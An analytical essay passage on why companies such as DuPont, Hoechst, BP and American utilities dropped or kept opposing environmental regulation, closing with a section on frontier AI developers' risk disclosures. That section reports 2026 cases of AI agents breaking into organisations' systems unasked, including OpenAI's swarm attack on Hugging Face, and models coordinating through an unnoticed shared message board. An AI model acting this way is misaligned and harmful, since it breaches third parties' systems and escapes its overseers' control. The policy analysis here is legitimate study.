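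Doing nothing was therefore risky for the EPA, but the agency could have chosen a much smaller cut than 85%. The Reagan administration was also divided, and in the summer of 1986 DuPont could not have known which side would win. A White House analysis helped settle the argument over the protocol by finding that doing nothing would cost far more than banning the chemicals, according to *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024), the National Security Archive's introduction to declassified documents.

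DuPont got the consistency it had asked for between U.S. rules and the treaty. The Los Angeles Times' *EPA Seeks Curbs on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* reported that in December 1987 the EPA proposed rules matching the protocol's 50% cut. The agency issued the final rules in August 1988. But the treaty did not fully protect the company from the risk of stricter U.S. rules, because by March 1988 Congress was considering bills that would have required larger cuts than the protocol.

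The threat does not fully explain why DuPont promised a total phase-out, since no American law yet required one. The company could have kept selling CFCs within the protocol's limits and lobbied against the bills.

### The profit from substitutes

CFCs were a small and not very profitable business for DuPont. They brought in about $600 million a year, or 2% of the company's sales. After-tax operating income was 1.6% of CFC sales in the late 1970s and about 3% in the early 1980s. At those margins, sales of $600 million would earn about $10 million to $18 million a year. The two most common CFCs were commodities that other companies could also make, so DuPont had to give large customers substantial discounts.

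DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of CFCs. It hoped that hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), related chemicals that do less damage to ozone, would meet up to 40% of future demand for CFCs. If it sold 40% of its previous volume at five times the old price, its sales would double to $1.2 billion. At ten times the old price, sales would reach $2.4 billion.

Higher sales would not guarantee higher profits, because substitutes cost more to make and needed new factories. DuPont had invested more than $500 million in alternatives by 1993. At the old 3% margin, it would make $36 million a year on $1.2 billion in sales and need about 14 years to recover the investment. At a 10% margin, it would make $120 million a year and need just over four years. The plan therefore depended on better margins, which DuPont expected because few companies had the expertise to compete.

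The market for substitutes depended on governments limiting CFCs, because customers would not pay five times as much for a substitute while they could still buy unlimited CFCs. According to Greenpeace, Glas said that regulation was about to eliminate 70% of a $3 billion world market, which left "a tremendous market potential".

Limits could also raise profits on CFCs themselves, because buyers would compete for a smaller supply. Time's *Help for the Ozone Layer* noted that the American rules might bring producers a windfall. The EPA considered a special tax to prevent this, and Congress later imposed one. DuPont did not raise its prices sharply when the limits took effect, apparently because it wanted to keep its customers for the substitutes.

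Some observers suspected that DuPont wanted limits because its CFC patents had expired. Mostafa Tolba, the former head of the UN Environment Programme, said that the industry supported the protocol because CFCs no longer had patent protection and companies could market new, more profitable compounds. DuPont officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that patent expiry had no influence on the decision. The original patents had expired in the 1940s, so their expiry cannot explain a change in 1986. Companies could still have supported the protocol because they expected to earn more from newer chemicals, as Tolba also said.

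European producers suspected that DuPont had made a technical breakthrough. Its research spending gives little support to this.

| Period | DuPont's spending on substitutes |
|---|---|
| Later 1970s | $3–4 million a year, or about $70 million in total according to Falkner |
| Early 1980s | None |
| Around 1986 | About $5 million |
| 1988 | Over $30 million |
| 1989 | Over $45 million |

The two figures for the later 1970s do not agree. Five years at $4 million a year comes to only $20 million, so Falkner's total may include other work, such as reformulating aerosols. The later trend is clearer, with DuPont's spending on substitutes rising from less than 1% of its CFC sales when it first supported a treaty to about 5% in 1988.

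Low spending in 1986 does not rule out a profit motive. DuPont had identified several possible replacements for CFCs by 1980, and in 1986 it estimated that, with the right government incentives, it could sell them in volume within about five years. It could sensibly have waited for a treaty to guarantee a market before building factories. The spending figures suggest that in 1986 DuPont was counting on a future business rather than protecting one it had already developed.

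That business was risky. In 1988 the company was relying on a compound called 134a to replace CFCs in refrigeration, but it expected safety testing to take at least five years. A promising substitute for an electronics solvent had already proved highly toxic to laboratory animals, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. Rivals in the United States, Europe and Japan were working on their own products.

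Some of the risks came true. Electronics companies switched to water-based cleaning or to processes that needed no cleaning instead of waiting for DuPont's solvent, which undercut the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business. In 1990 Congress limited HCFCs too. DuPont may have earned less from the change than it had hoped, but we cannot infer from this what its managers expected when they made the decision.

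### Reputation and the senators' letter

DuPont had been trying to improve its relations with government since 1974, when Irving Shapiro became chairman. He thought the chemical industry's usual strategy of publicly opposing environmental laws was counterproductive. Under him, DuPont helped to draft a law on testing new chemicals, and in 1980 it broke with the industry's trade association to support a law on cleaning up hazardous waste. This experience made it easier for DuPont to work with regulators in 1986. But DuPont also founded the Alliance while Shapiro was chairman, so his approach does not explain why the company changed its CFC policy in 1986.

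The senators' letter of February 1988 embarrassed DuPont by reminding it of its pledge. Company officials said the letter had not affected the decision to phase out CFCs. On the day of the announcement they visited several senators to explain the new policy, but not Robert Stafford, who had instigated the letter. The omission suggests they resented the letter, but does not show that they acted because of it. Heckert's refusal had still made it harder for DuPont to stay silent when the panel reported a serious loss of ozone less than two weeks later.

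Concern for reputation mainly helps explain why DuPont announced the phase-out first and alone. DuPont's vice-president for external affairs, Malloy, argued that other producers would publicly leave the business if DuPont did not, and he wanted the company to get most of the credit. Mike Harris of ICI, a British competitor, played down the announcement, saying it had been clear for some time that the main CFCs would disappear.

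The announcement hurt DuPont commercially, because companies that used CFCs had been its political allies and now worried about CFC supplies for equipment they already owned. In August, The Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes* reported fears that existing products would be "left high and dry" if production ended by 2000.

Personal motives probably played a part too. Glas told the *New York Times* that the decision had felt good and that his children had called it fantastic (Abbotts 1990, *Making of the Ozone Hole*). But he was describing his feelings after the announcement, and he had also signed the cautious statement of 1986.

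### A simple model of when a firm supports a treaty

These explanations overlap, because new evidence of ozone loss made strict American rules more likely, and strict rules anywhere would increase demand for substitutes. A simple model helps show how the motives combine.

Suppose a firm expects one of two outcomes if there is no treaty. Its own government may impose strict national rules, with probability q, or leave it alone, with probability 1 − q. The firm supports the treaty when:

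value under the treaty > q × value under national rules + (1 − q) × value with no rules

Suppose, for illustration, that a CFC business is worth 10 with no rules, 8 under a treaty that limits growth everywhere, and 2 under strict national rules that foreign competitors can ignore. If q is the chance of strict national rules without a treaty, the expected value of the business without a treaty is 2q + 10(1 − q), or 10 − 8q. The firm supports the treaty when this is less than 8, which happens when q is above 0.25. A company that thinks strict national rules have a one-in-three chance would therefore prefer the treaty, even though it would rather have no limits at all.

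The model also shows why a company might support a weak treaty and oppose a strict one.

| Treaty | Value to the firm | Chance of national rules above which the firm supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on growth | 8 | 25% |
| Deep cuts, with no profitable substitutes | 5 | 62.5% |
| Deep cuts, with profitable substitutes | 11 | Any |

If DuPont thought in 1986 that the chance of strict American rules was between 25% and 62.5%, it would have accepted a limit on growth but resisted deep cuts, as it did. Once it expected substitutes to be more profitable than CFCs, it would have supported deep cuts whatever Congress or the EPA did. That would fit its conduct in 1991, when its executives encouraged the EPA to speed up the phase-out.

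The basic model assumes that a treaty removes the risk of national rules. If a 20% chance of strict national rules remained after governments signed, the limit on growth would be worth only 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.8, and the firm would support it only if the chance of national rules without a treaty was above 40%. This helps explain why DuPont asked for American regulation to follow the treaty, and why the bills in Congress made the Montreal Protocol less valuable to it.

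A firm can also try to lower q by lobbying, which may be cheaper than accepting a treaty. DuPont helped found the Alliance for this purpose in 1980. New rules became less likely after Reagan took office, and the company stopped spending on substitutes. The model would predict both decisions, but estimates of ozone loss were falling at the same time, so we can't tell from this period whether DuPont was responding to politics or to science.

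## Why some other firms left the opposition and others stayed

DuPont came to support limits on CFCs when it thought strict American rules were likely and expected to sell the substitutes. Companies that faced no such threat at home, or had nothing else to sell, had less reason to change sides. In the 1990s Kenneth Oye and James Maxwell studied companies that had backed environmental rules. They argued that this support was most dependable when the rules benefited the companies, for example by creating a new market or limiting their rivals. A rule can help one company and hurt another in the same industry, so industries often split.

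### The CFC producers that followed late

The French government controlled Atochem's parent company, and there was almost no chance that it would impose strict rules, so a treaty could only make Atochem's business less valuable. According to Falkner, Atochem opposed the Montreal Protocol until the end of the negotiations and declared its support soon after governments had signed. By then it could not keep its old market, and DuPont had already restarted its research on substitutes.

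In late 1987 and early 1988 the CFC producers, thirteen of them at first, set up two joint programmes to test the toxicity and environmental effects of possible substitutes. They competed over almost everything else, including which substitutes governments should allow. DuPont, Atochem and the Italian firm Montedison expanded production of HCFCs, which contain chlorine, and also developed HFCs, which do not. ICI built no new HCFC capacity and tried to persuade the British government that an early switch to HFCs was feasible.

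The producers' choices affected the next round of negotiations. A few years earlier the United States had been pressing Europe to act, but by the early 1990s most European governments wanted tighter limits on HCFCs, while the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy was warning American officials against hasty cuts.

The German producer Hoechst fits the model best. In December 1988 a parliamentary commission called for a 95% cut in CFCs, and Hoechst responded by supporting an eventual phase-out. In April 1989 it adopted a target of 1995, as did Solvay, the only other German producer. Both companies urged their government to seek matching cuts across Europe. A firm that expects strict rules at home would want this so that foreign rivals can't keep selling what it has to give up.

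Hoechst could also afford to stop making CFCs, which brought in about 0.5% of its annual sales of around 40 billion marks. It was moving from cheap bulk chemicals to more profitable ones. The company had already decided to stop when Greenpeace activists climbed cranes at its Frankfurt plant in the summer of 1989, but Greenpeace had been campaigning against it since late 1987, and that earlier pressure may have contributed. Hoechst ended production in 1994, before any other chemical company.

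### The companies that used CFCs

Most companies that bought CFCs paid little attention to the treaty until governments had signed it. They assumed that chemical companies would find replacements or that governments would allow plenty of time. CFCs were a cost to them, so a limit threatened them only if the alternative was expensive or did not work.

Hydrocarbons already worked as propellants in American sprays, but European aerosol makers at first hoped to use HCFCs, which required few changes to their factories. Then Johnson Wax and Talbec began advertising "ozone friendly" sprays, and the rest of the industry switched to hydrocarbons within two years. Hydrocarbons required more upfront investment but were cheaper to buy. The chemical producers lost the aerosol market, and European governments could consider stricter limits at the 1990 treaty conference.

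Electronics manufacturers had said they could not do without CFC-113, which they used to clean circuit boards. The US military, the world's largest buyer of electronics, required CFC solvents. But cleaning was a small part of the product's cost, and the manufacturers did not depend on chemical companies for new technology. Once AT&T and others had shown that alternatives worked, the industry switched quickly. World consumption of CFC-113 fell 54%, from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 tonnes in 1992.

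Refrigeration and air-conditioning firms moved slowly. Their use of ozone-depleting chemicals rose from about 420,000 tonnes in 1985 to more than 480,000 in 1990, although governments had agreed to cut CFCs. The firms worked closely with the chemical producers and waited for them to supply a replacement that would fit existing designs.

### The British electricity board

The Central Electricity Generating Board had a monopoly on power generation in England and Wales, so it could pass the cost of scrubbers on to its customers without losing them to a rival. Suppose its business was worth 10 with no limits, 9.5 with a modest programme of its own and 9 under a stricter one imposed by the European Community. Its largest possible loss would then be 1, compared with 8 in the DuPont example. With so little to lose, scientific evidence and diplomatic pressure could determine whether it kept opposing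 limits.

By 1986 the board's own experts had accepted the evidence, and since 1983 the European Commission had been proposing a law to cut emissions from large power stations. A limited programme may have looked better than waiting for that law.

The board agreed to fit scrubbers at only three power stations. The government broke up the board in 1990 and sold most of it. Its successors faced competition and complied more cheaply by building gas-fired power stations, which emit almost no sulphur, and fitting scrubbers to fewer coal stations than the board had planned.

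### US utilities and tradable permits

American utilities disagreed about acid rain because they burned different fuels. Utilities in the Midwest relied on local high-sulphur coal, while others burned western coal or gas, ran nuclear plants, or had already installed scrubbers. New York passed its own acid rain law in 1984 and Wisconsin in 1986. Utilities in those states would have to cut emissions with or without a national law, so they had reason to want one that also covered the Midwest.

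This split did not help the bills' supporters for most of the 1980s, because each group opposed a different version. A 1983 bill would have helped pay for scrubbers at the 50 dirtiest plants with a fee of a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour on most electricity, or up to $9 a year for a household using 9,000 kilowatt-hours. The fee made the bill easier for Midwestern utilities to accept, but customers elsewhere would have paid for a problem they had not caused. Without the fee, the Midwest would have had to pay nearly the whole cost.

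Tradable permits offered a way around this. Suppose the law requires two utilities to cut 10,000 tons each, at a cost of $100 a ton for the first and $400 a ton for the second.

| | First utility | Second utility | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trading | Cuts 10,000 tons for $1 million | Cuts 10,000 tons for $4 million | $5 million |
| Trading at $200 a ton | Cuts 20,000 tons for $2 million and sells 10,000 permits for $2 million | Buys 10,000 permits for $2 million | $2 million |

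The total cut is the same, but the first utility now pays nothing overall and the second pays half as much. In the model, trading makes the business worth more under the law, so it takes less fear of something worse for a company to accept the law.

Congress could also use the permits to compensate regions that would lose under the law, because it gave most of them away. It set aside an extra 200,000 permits a year, from 1995 to 1999, for plants in Illinois, Indiana and Ohio. At the 1996 price of about $100, these were worth about $20 million a year. This made the law cheaper for the Midwestern utilities but did not win most of them over.

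Producers of high-sulphur coal would have preferred compulsory scrubbers, because plants with scrubbers could keep burning their coal. The 1990 law let utilities buy low-sulphur coal instead. Many did so and saved money, and the high-sulphur producers lost those customers.

### The companies that left the Global Climate Coalition

The Climate Investigations Center counts nine companies that left the GCC between 1996 and 2000: five oil companies, two carmakers, a chemical manufacturer and a utility. Other accounts also name nine, but theirs include three oil companies, three carmakers and two chemical companies.

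| Company | When it left | Reason it gave at the time |
|---|---|---|
| BP | October 1996 | Explained its view of climate change in May 1997 |
| DuPont | Date uncertain | Not known |
| Shell | 1998 | Not known |
| Dow | By January 2000 | Not known |
| Ford | December 1999 | Membership made its environmental work less credible |
| DaimlerChrysler | January 2000 | Growing evidence of warming; preferred to speak for itself |
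| Texaco | Early 2000 | Preferred to speak for itself or through broader groups |
| Southern Company | Early 2000 | Not known |
| General Motors | March 2000 | Wanted "more of a global focus" |

BP's departure date comes from Brulle, and those for Shell and Ford come from Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group. The main uncertainty is whether BP left first, because the Earth Policy Institute, an environmental research group, reports that DuPont had already left when BP announced its departure. The *Christian Science Monitor*'s *Businesses take 'greener' stand on global warming* lists Dow and DaimlerChrysler among the companies that had withdrawn by late January 2000. The last five companies' reasons for leaving come mainly from Dunn's *Fossil fuel coalition is burning out*. *Global Climate Coalition*, on the campaigners' wiki SourceWatch, also lists American Electric Power, a founding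 member, as having left, but no other account confirms this.

The last companies to resign from the Global Climate Coalition (GCC) did so just before it stopped accepting companies as members. General Motors gave notice on 13 March 2000, and the next day the GCC announced that only trade associations could be members from then on. Its director, Glenn Kelly, presented the change as a way to return the debate to the "real issues" (*GCC announces 2nd phase of strategic restructuring*, 2000). Companies that had not resigned also lost their membership, so their absence afterwards does not show that they had changed their minds.

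### BP's reasons

In a speech at Stanford University on 19 May 1997, seven months after BP had left, its chief executive, John Browne, argued that the time to consider policy was when the possibility of a link between greenhouse gases and climate change "cannot be discounted", without waiting for conclusive proof (Browne, 1997, *Climate Change Speech*). The industry had usually asked for certainty first. An unnamed industry figure told the *Los Angeles Times* that Browne was "out of the church" (*Oil Executive Breaks With Industry*).

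Browne rejected sudden, drastic limits on carbon, which he called "surely wrong". He wanted gradual steps and emissions trading modelled on the American sulphur programme. BP was working with the Environmental Defense Fund on a voluntary version.

BP had some substitutes to sell, but not enough to replace oil. It held 10% of the world solar market and aimed for $1 billion in solar sales within a decade. Greenpeace compared the $20 million a year that BP invested in solar with the more than $4 billion that BP spent on exploration and production in 1998, about 200 times as much. DuPont could expect to replace its CFC sales with a more expensive product, but BP could not expect the same from solar power.

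In the business school case study *Should Business Influence the Science and Politics of Global Environmental Change?* (van den Hove, Le Menestrel and de Bettignies, 2001), BP's environmental adviser Klaus Kohlhase lists the reasons for leaving the opposition as pressure from governments, the need to keep customers, reputation, employees and, increasingly, unions. BP was a British company, and European governments were more likely than the American government to limit emissions. David Levy and Ans Kolk, who compared the large oil companies, also found that each company's home country and history shaped its first response to climate change.

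BP later promised to cut its own emissions to 10% below the 1990 level by 2010, a small cut compared with the size of its business. Browne put emissions from BP's operations at about 9 million tonnes of carbon a year, and at about 95 million once its customers had burned its products. A 10% cut in the first figure is roughly 1% of the second.

### Campaign pressure or a dead treaty

Brulle reports that shareholder resolutions and a campaign by the environmental group Ozone Action pushed companies to leave. A GCC official gave him a different explanation, saying that many American companies thought the Senate would never ratify Kyoto, "so they turned their attention elsewhere".

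Both could be true, since a company weighs the benefits of membership against its costs. Suppose ratification would cost a company $1 billion, and its membership lowers the chance of ratification by 0.1 percentage points. Membership is then worth $1 million. If the Senate has already made ratification very unlikely, membership may lower the chance by only 0.01 points and be worth $100,000. If the company expects bad publicity from membership to cost it $500,000, it would stay in the first case and leave in the second. It would still benefit from the GCC's lobbying after leaving.

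The treaty's hopeless position in the Senate cannot explain BP's departure, which came nine months before the Senate passed the Byrd-Hagel resolution. It fits the later departures better, but Ford left 29 months after that vote, so something else must have determined when it left. Kelly blamed "fringe environmental groups" for Ford's decision. He wanted to discredit the campaigners, but by blaming them he conceded that they had influenced a major member. Ford's departure made General Motors and DaimlerChrysler more conspicuous as members, and both left within about three months.

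In its 2001 climate report, Ford gave a more flattering account of its change of position. It credited the scientific consensus and said that in the late 1990s "we started listening". But in 1999 its spokesperson had described membership as an obstacle to the credibility of its environmental work, and a company could leave for that reason without changing its mind about the treaty.

A company could gain good publicity by leaving while giving up little. Bernard Tramier of the French oil company Elf, which never joined the Global Climate Coalition (GCC), told van den Hove and colleagues that some companies had gained great benefits by "conspicuously leaving".

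### What the leavers lobbied for afterwards

Companies that left the GCC usually changed their allies more than their policy. Ford, for example, still opposed ratifying the Kyoto Protocol after it left. According to *Global Climate Coalition (GCC)*, a page on the campaign site DeSmog, the five companies that left from December 1999 said their position on the protocol had not changed. When Dunn wrote, none of the five had tried to join the more cooperative business groups on climate.

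BP went further by setting up a trading scheme among its own business units and joining the business council of the Pew Center on Global Climate Change, whose members accepted that the science justified action. But it stayed in the American Petroleum Institute, which remained a member of the GCC after March 2000. According to a group of activist investors, BP prohibited the institute from using BP's dues for work against climate policy. The ban is hard to enforce, because the dues BP pays for other work could free up money for that purpose.

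William O'Keefe, who had led the GCC, told van den Hove and colleagues that he saw no significant difference between BP's actions and ExxonMobil's apart from the trading scheme. He had a reason to play down BP's departure, but Greenpeace also complained of a gap between BP's words and its investments.

The clearest change came in January 2007, when BP America, DuPont, Duke Energy, PG&E and six other companies joined four environmental groups in calling for strong national limits on greenhouse gases (Pew Charitable Trusts, *Major Businesses and Environmental Leaders Unite to Call for Swift Action*, 2007). The four companies named here had all taken part in the GCC. BP left the new alliance in February 2010, while the Waxman-Markey bill was stalled in the Senate.

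Jonas Meckling, who has studied business coalitions on carbon trading, distinguishes companies that support a rule from those that hedge. A hedging company expects to lose from limits but thinks they are coming, so it lobbies for a cheaper design. This describes BP's campaign for emissions trading better than DuPont's support for a CFC phase-out, which was likely to open a new market for the company.

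### Why coal producers and coal-burning utilities stayed

A treaty protected DuPont from foreign competitors, but a climate treaty would not have given coal companies the same advantage. American coal companies sold most of their coal at home, where their main rivals were natural gas and nuclear power. A treaty would restrict foreign coal producers too, but it would not stop American power companies from switching to gas.

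Suppose a coal business is worth 10 with no limits and 3 under strict limits, whether a treaty or a national law imposes them. If q is again the chance of national limits, the business is worth 10 − 7q on average without a treaty. That is more than the 3 it is worth with a treaty, unless national limits are certain, in which case the treaty makes no difference. Coal companies also had no substitute to sell, so opposing every limit was their best commercial choice.

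Utilities could switch fuels, but those with many coal plants would lose money they had already invested in them. A coal plant emits about one tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, a gas plant about 0.4 and a nuclear plant almost none. A carbon price of $20 a tonne would therefore add $20 to the cost of a megawatt-hour from coal and $8 to the cost of one from gas. If gas plants set the market price, a nuclear plant would earn $8 more per megawatt-hour and a coal plant $12 less. PG&E, a founding member of the GCC, owned almost no coal plants, which helps explain why it later supported limits.

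The electric utility industry had considered acting early. *Global Climate Coalition documents reveal the electric utility industry's role*, by the campaign group the Energy and Policy Institute, describes a 1984 report for the Edison Electric Institute that recommended looking for "positive anticipatory strategies" on carbon dioxide. But the report also quoted an expert who called regulation "ludicrous", and in 1989 the Edison institute helped to found the GCC.

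Leaving the GCC didn't necessarily end a utility's ties to coal. Southern Company, the largest American electric utility when it left, was still a member of a coal-power lobby about two decades later, as was American Electric Power. Utilities could still prefer regulation when the alternative was worse. During the first Trump administration, the Edison institute argued against withdrawing the EPA's finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, because withdrawal could expose utilities to lawsuits from citizens and states.

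### Conditions that make a change of side more likely

A company seems more likely to change sides if it expects its own government to impose rules anyway, has something else to sell or use, and depends little on the product. The table compares firms that could have changed sides.

| Firm | Strict rules likely or already agreed? | Alternative to sell or use? | Small part of its business? | What it did |
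|---|---|---|---|---|
| DuPont, 1986–88 | Yes | In development | Yes | Supported limits, then a phase-out |
| Hoechst, 1988–89 | Yes | In development | Yes | Ended production early |
| Electronics makers, after 1987 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Switched quickly |
| Refrigerator makers, around 1990 | Yes | Yes, for household models | Yes | Resisted |
| BP, 1996–97 | In Europe | Partly | No | Left the GCC and backed trading |
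| Exxon, 1996–2000 | In Europe | Partly | No | Kept opposing Kyoto |
| Coal producers | Not in the United States | No | No | Kept opposing limits |

The refrigerator makers met all three conditions and still resisted. They could have used hydrocarbons, an existing technology, but Falkner found that their close ties to the chemical producers kept them waiting for HFCs. In June 1992 Greenpeace persuaded DKK Scharfenstein, a nearly bankrupt East German manufacturer, to build ten refrigerators that used hydrocarbons. The larger German makers campaigned against hydrocarbons and then adopted them, and by 1996 hydrocarbon systems accounted for 90% of the German household market. DKK Scharfenstein had less to lose than its competitors, which had to respond once it had shown that the product could sell.

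American manufacturers did not follow, because safety regulations effectively kept hydrocarbon refrigerators off the market and the industry had already invested in HFCs. So even when a substitute exists, a company may not change its position if national rules or its suppliers make switching difficult.

Exxon is harder to explain because its circumstances were so similar to BP's. It also sold oil and gas in Europe and faced shareholder resolutions, one of which won 5.4% of the vote in 1999. But it was an American company with influence in a Senate that opposed the treaty, and it had already tried solar power in the 1970s and given it up. Brian Flannery, an Exxon scientist, said no when van den Hove and colleagues asked him whether the company's stance on climate change was hurting its business.

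## What frontier AI developers say and disclose about risk

The CFC producers, the utilities and the Global Climate Coalition (GCC) played down the danger of their products. Several leading AI developers instead warn that the systems they are building could cause a catastrophe. A company that issues such warnings can still mislead governments by withholding its own findings, withdrawing a promise when keeping it becomes expensive, or talking about distant dangers to draw attention away from harm it is causing now.

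### Public positions on the evidence

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published detailed warnings. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on companies to improve their models more slowly, and gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had begun to help build its own successors, which he thought had made progress drastically faster since the summer. The second was an attack in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability at the time, but nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face.

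Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. This is one executive's judgement. The evidence for the July attack is much stronger, because Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated it.

Amodei wrote that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about the risks from the weak models of that time. He said he now wanted extra time to study current models and make them safer. DuPont had asked governments to delay controls until researchers finished their work, whereas Amodei was asking companies to build more slowly so that researchers could catch up.

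In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) rejected a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first. He argued that the right choices could make the risks "very small". Some people who worry about AI think this is too optimistic. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, with barely any argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

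The headline of CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying "For too long the industry lied" about AI risks. If that is true, some developers did what the GCC did, but proving it would take internal documents.

A few hours after Amodei's second essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass people. They argued that even a perfectly aligned system, one that does what its makers intend, might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve, but developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold of capability. The company suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text.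 Altman called the limits a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

Google DeepMind's published commitments are more guarded than Anthropic's. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) compares the two. Anthropic wrote that it "will notify" the US government if a model needed more than the company's baseline protections. Google DeepMind wrote that if a model posed a serious risk it had not reduced, it "aims to share information" with the appropriate authorities. Google has also acknowledged one of the trends that alarmed Amodei, the use of AI to improve AI. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which mocks Anthropic's proposals, quotes Google's Logan Kilpatrick as saying in September that the company was seeing "early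 signs of recursive self-improvement". It also reports that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November.

Other companies are more sceptical of slowing down. In September, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety concerns, as ETV Bharat reported. Nvidia, which sells most of the chips that developers use, also has a safety policy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that Nvidia puts more weight than most on risks in particular uses of AI, rather than focusing only on catastrophes. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, called Amodei's plan a very dangerous idea, according to Freedom Bunker. He mainly objected that officials would have the power to shut AI down, and that Amodei did not explain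 how anyone would keep those officials in check. He also expected the largest companies to end up writing the rules.

These are mostly opinions about policy, which a person can hold while accepting all the evidence on risk.

### What developers publish and what only they can see

When developers release a new model, they usually publish a system card that reports the capabilities and risks they tested for and the safeguards they added. *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* (Samadi, 2026) traces how a concern ends up in a system card. The developer sets a threshold for a dangerous capability, tests the model against it, designs safeguards, reviews the results internally and then selects what to disclose. The company's own staff make most of these decisions, so a reader often can't tell which results they left out.

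The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* graded nine developers. For sharing information, Anthropic received a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B-, and Meta a D+. No company scored above a D+ for existential safety, which concerns AI that could threaten humanity's survival. The institute campaigns for limits on AI and published an open letter in 2023 calling for a pause, so it may grade safety preparations harshly. But it has no obvious reason to favour Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which scored best on disclosure and are also the companies whose own documents acknowledge severe risks.

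A grade for disclosure can't show what a company has withheld. Reviewers for the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), objected that companies said too little about some key risks and that the companies' outside reviewers were not truly independent. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scored 13 companies, also relies partly on information the companies provide.

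Normally, only the developer can see a model during training, the logs of what its agents did, and the models it uses internally and never sells. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was an internal model that OpenAI had not intended to release, so customers would never have received a system card for it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that reporting on internal models would give outsiders a record to check later claims against, but accepts that developers may have legitimate concerns about what they reveal.

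Sometimes a developer has not examined its own evidence. According to Mowshowitz in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, OpenAI spent months training models that had access to what was in effect a shared message board, and discovered this only after the Hugging Face attack. The GCC's science committee wrote an assessment and then cut it, whereas OpenAI had the logs but apparently did not know what was in them. A rule requiring companies to publish their findings would not have helped in OpenAI's case, because there was no finding to publish.

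Developers can also give outsiders access, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it invited METR to examine its internal data and interview its staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that much of the acceleration came from AI itself, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Outsiders could not have established these findings from system cards. They were also inconvenient for Anthropic in that they strengthened the case for controls on the company's own work.

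### How the incidents of 2026 came out

KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several cases in which AI models broke into other organisations' systems, mostly during security tests. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by the AI law institute LawAI, adds two more.

| Incident | How it came out |
|---|---|
| RubyGems, a registry of software packages (May) | OpenAI did not report it to the European Union's AI Office |
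| Three companies, by Google's Gemini (May) | Google disclosed it on 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* inquired |
| An Australian government health portal (June) | OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government in September |
| Hugging Face, by OpenAI's agents (July) | Hugging Face detected it, and OpenAI took responsibility about a week later |
| Three organisations, by Anthropic's Claude | Anthropic found it by reviewing 141,000 test runs, and announced it on 30 July without naming the organisations |
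| One company, by Meta's Muse | Meta blamed a misconfigured test run by Irregular, a security firm |

In the Australian case, which involved access to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, OpenAI took about two months to discover the breach and did not tell the government until the following month. The first delay suggests that it was not monitoring its agents well enough. The second could have been an ordinary investigation, since companies often work out what happened before they report it, but the government could not protect patients' records from the breach until it knew about it.

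Google's case is harder to interpret. It disclosed the attacks four months after they happened, but it is unclear when it discovered them and so how long it stayed silent. It disclosed them after a newspaper asked questions, so it is also unclear whether it would otherwise have done so.

These gaps are short compared with the 14 years between the GCC's cut to its science paper and the *New York Times* report on it. But the comparison makes the developers look better than it should, because it counts only incidents that have already come to light. For most of those 14 years, the GCC's papers also looked harmless or were not public.

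The law leaves developers much discretion over what they disclose. The EU's AI Act requires them to report "serious incidents" involving their most capable models, but its definition covers deaths, serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. LawAI explains that "property" seems to mean physical objects. On that reading, a company may not have to report that its agents broke into another firm's computers. The European Commission's guidelines count serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but the guidelines are not binding.

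OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident anyway, but not about the RubyGems one. It may have thought only the Hugging Face incident was serious enough to report, or it may have reported that incident because Hugging Face had already made it public. OpenAI has not said whether it told the office about the Australian breach.

California's law is even narrower. According to LawAI, three of its four kinds of reportable incident require physical harm to have occurred, and its category for catastrophic risk starts at 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. If an AI agent escapes its test environment and attacks a company, the developer often won't have to tell the state. The law therefore has some of the weakness of the CFC panel's 1981 test, because officials may not receive a report until after the harm has occurred.

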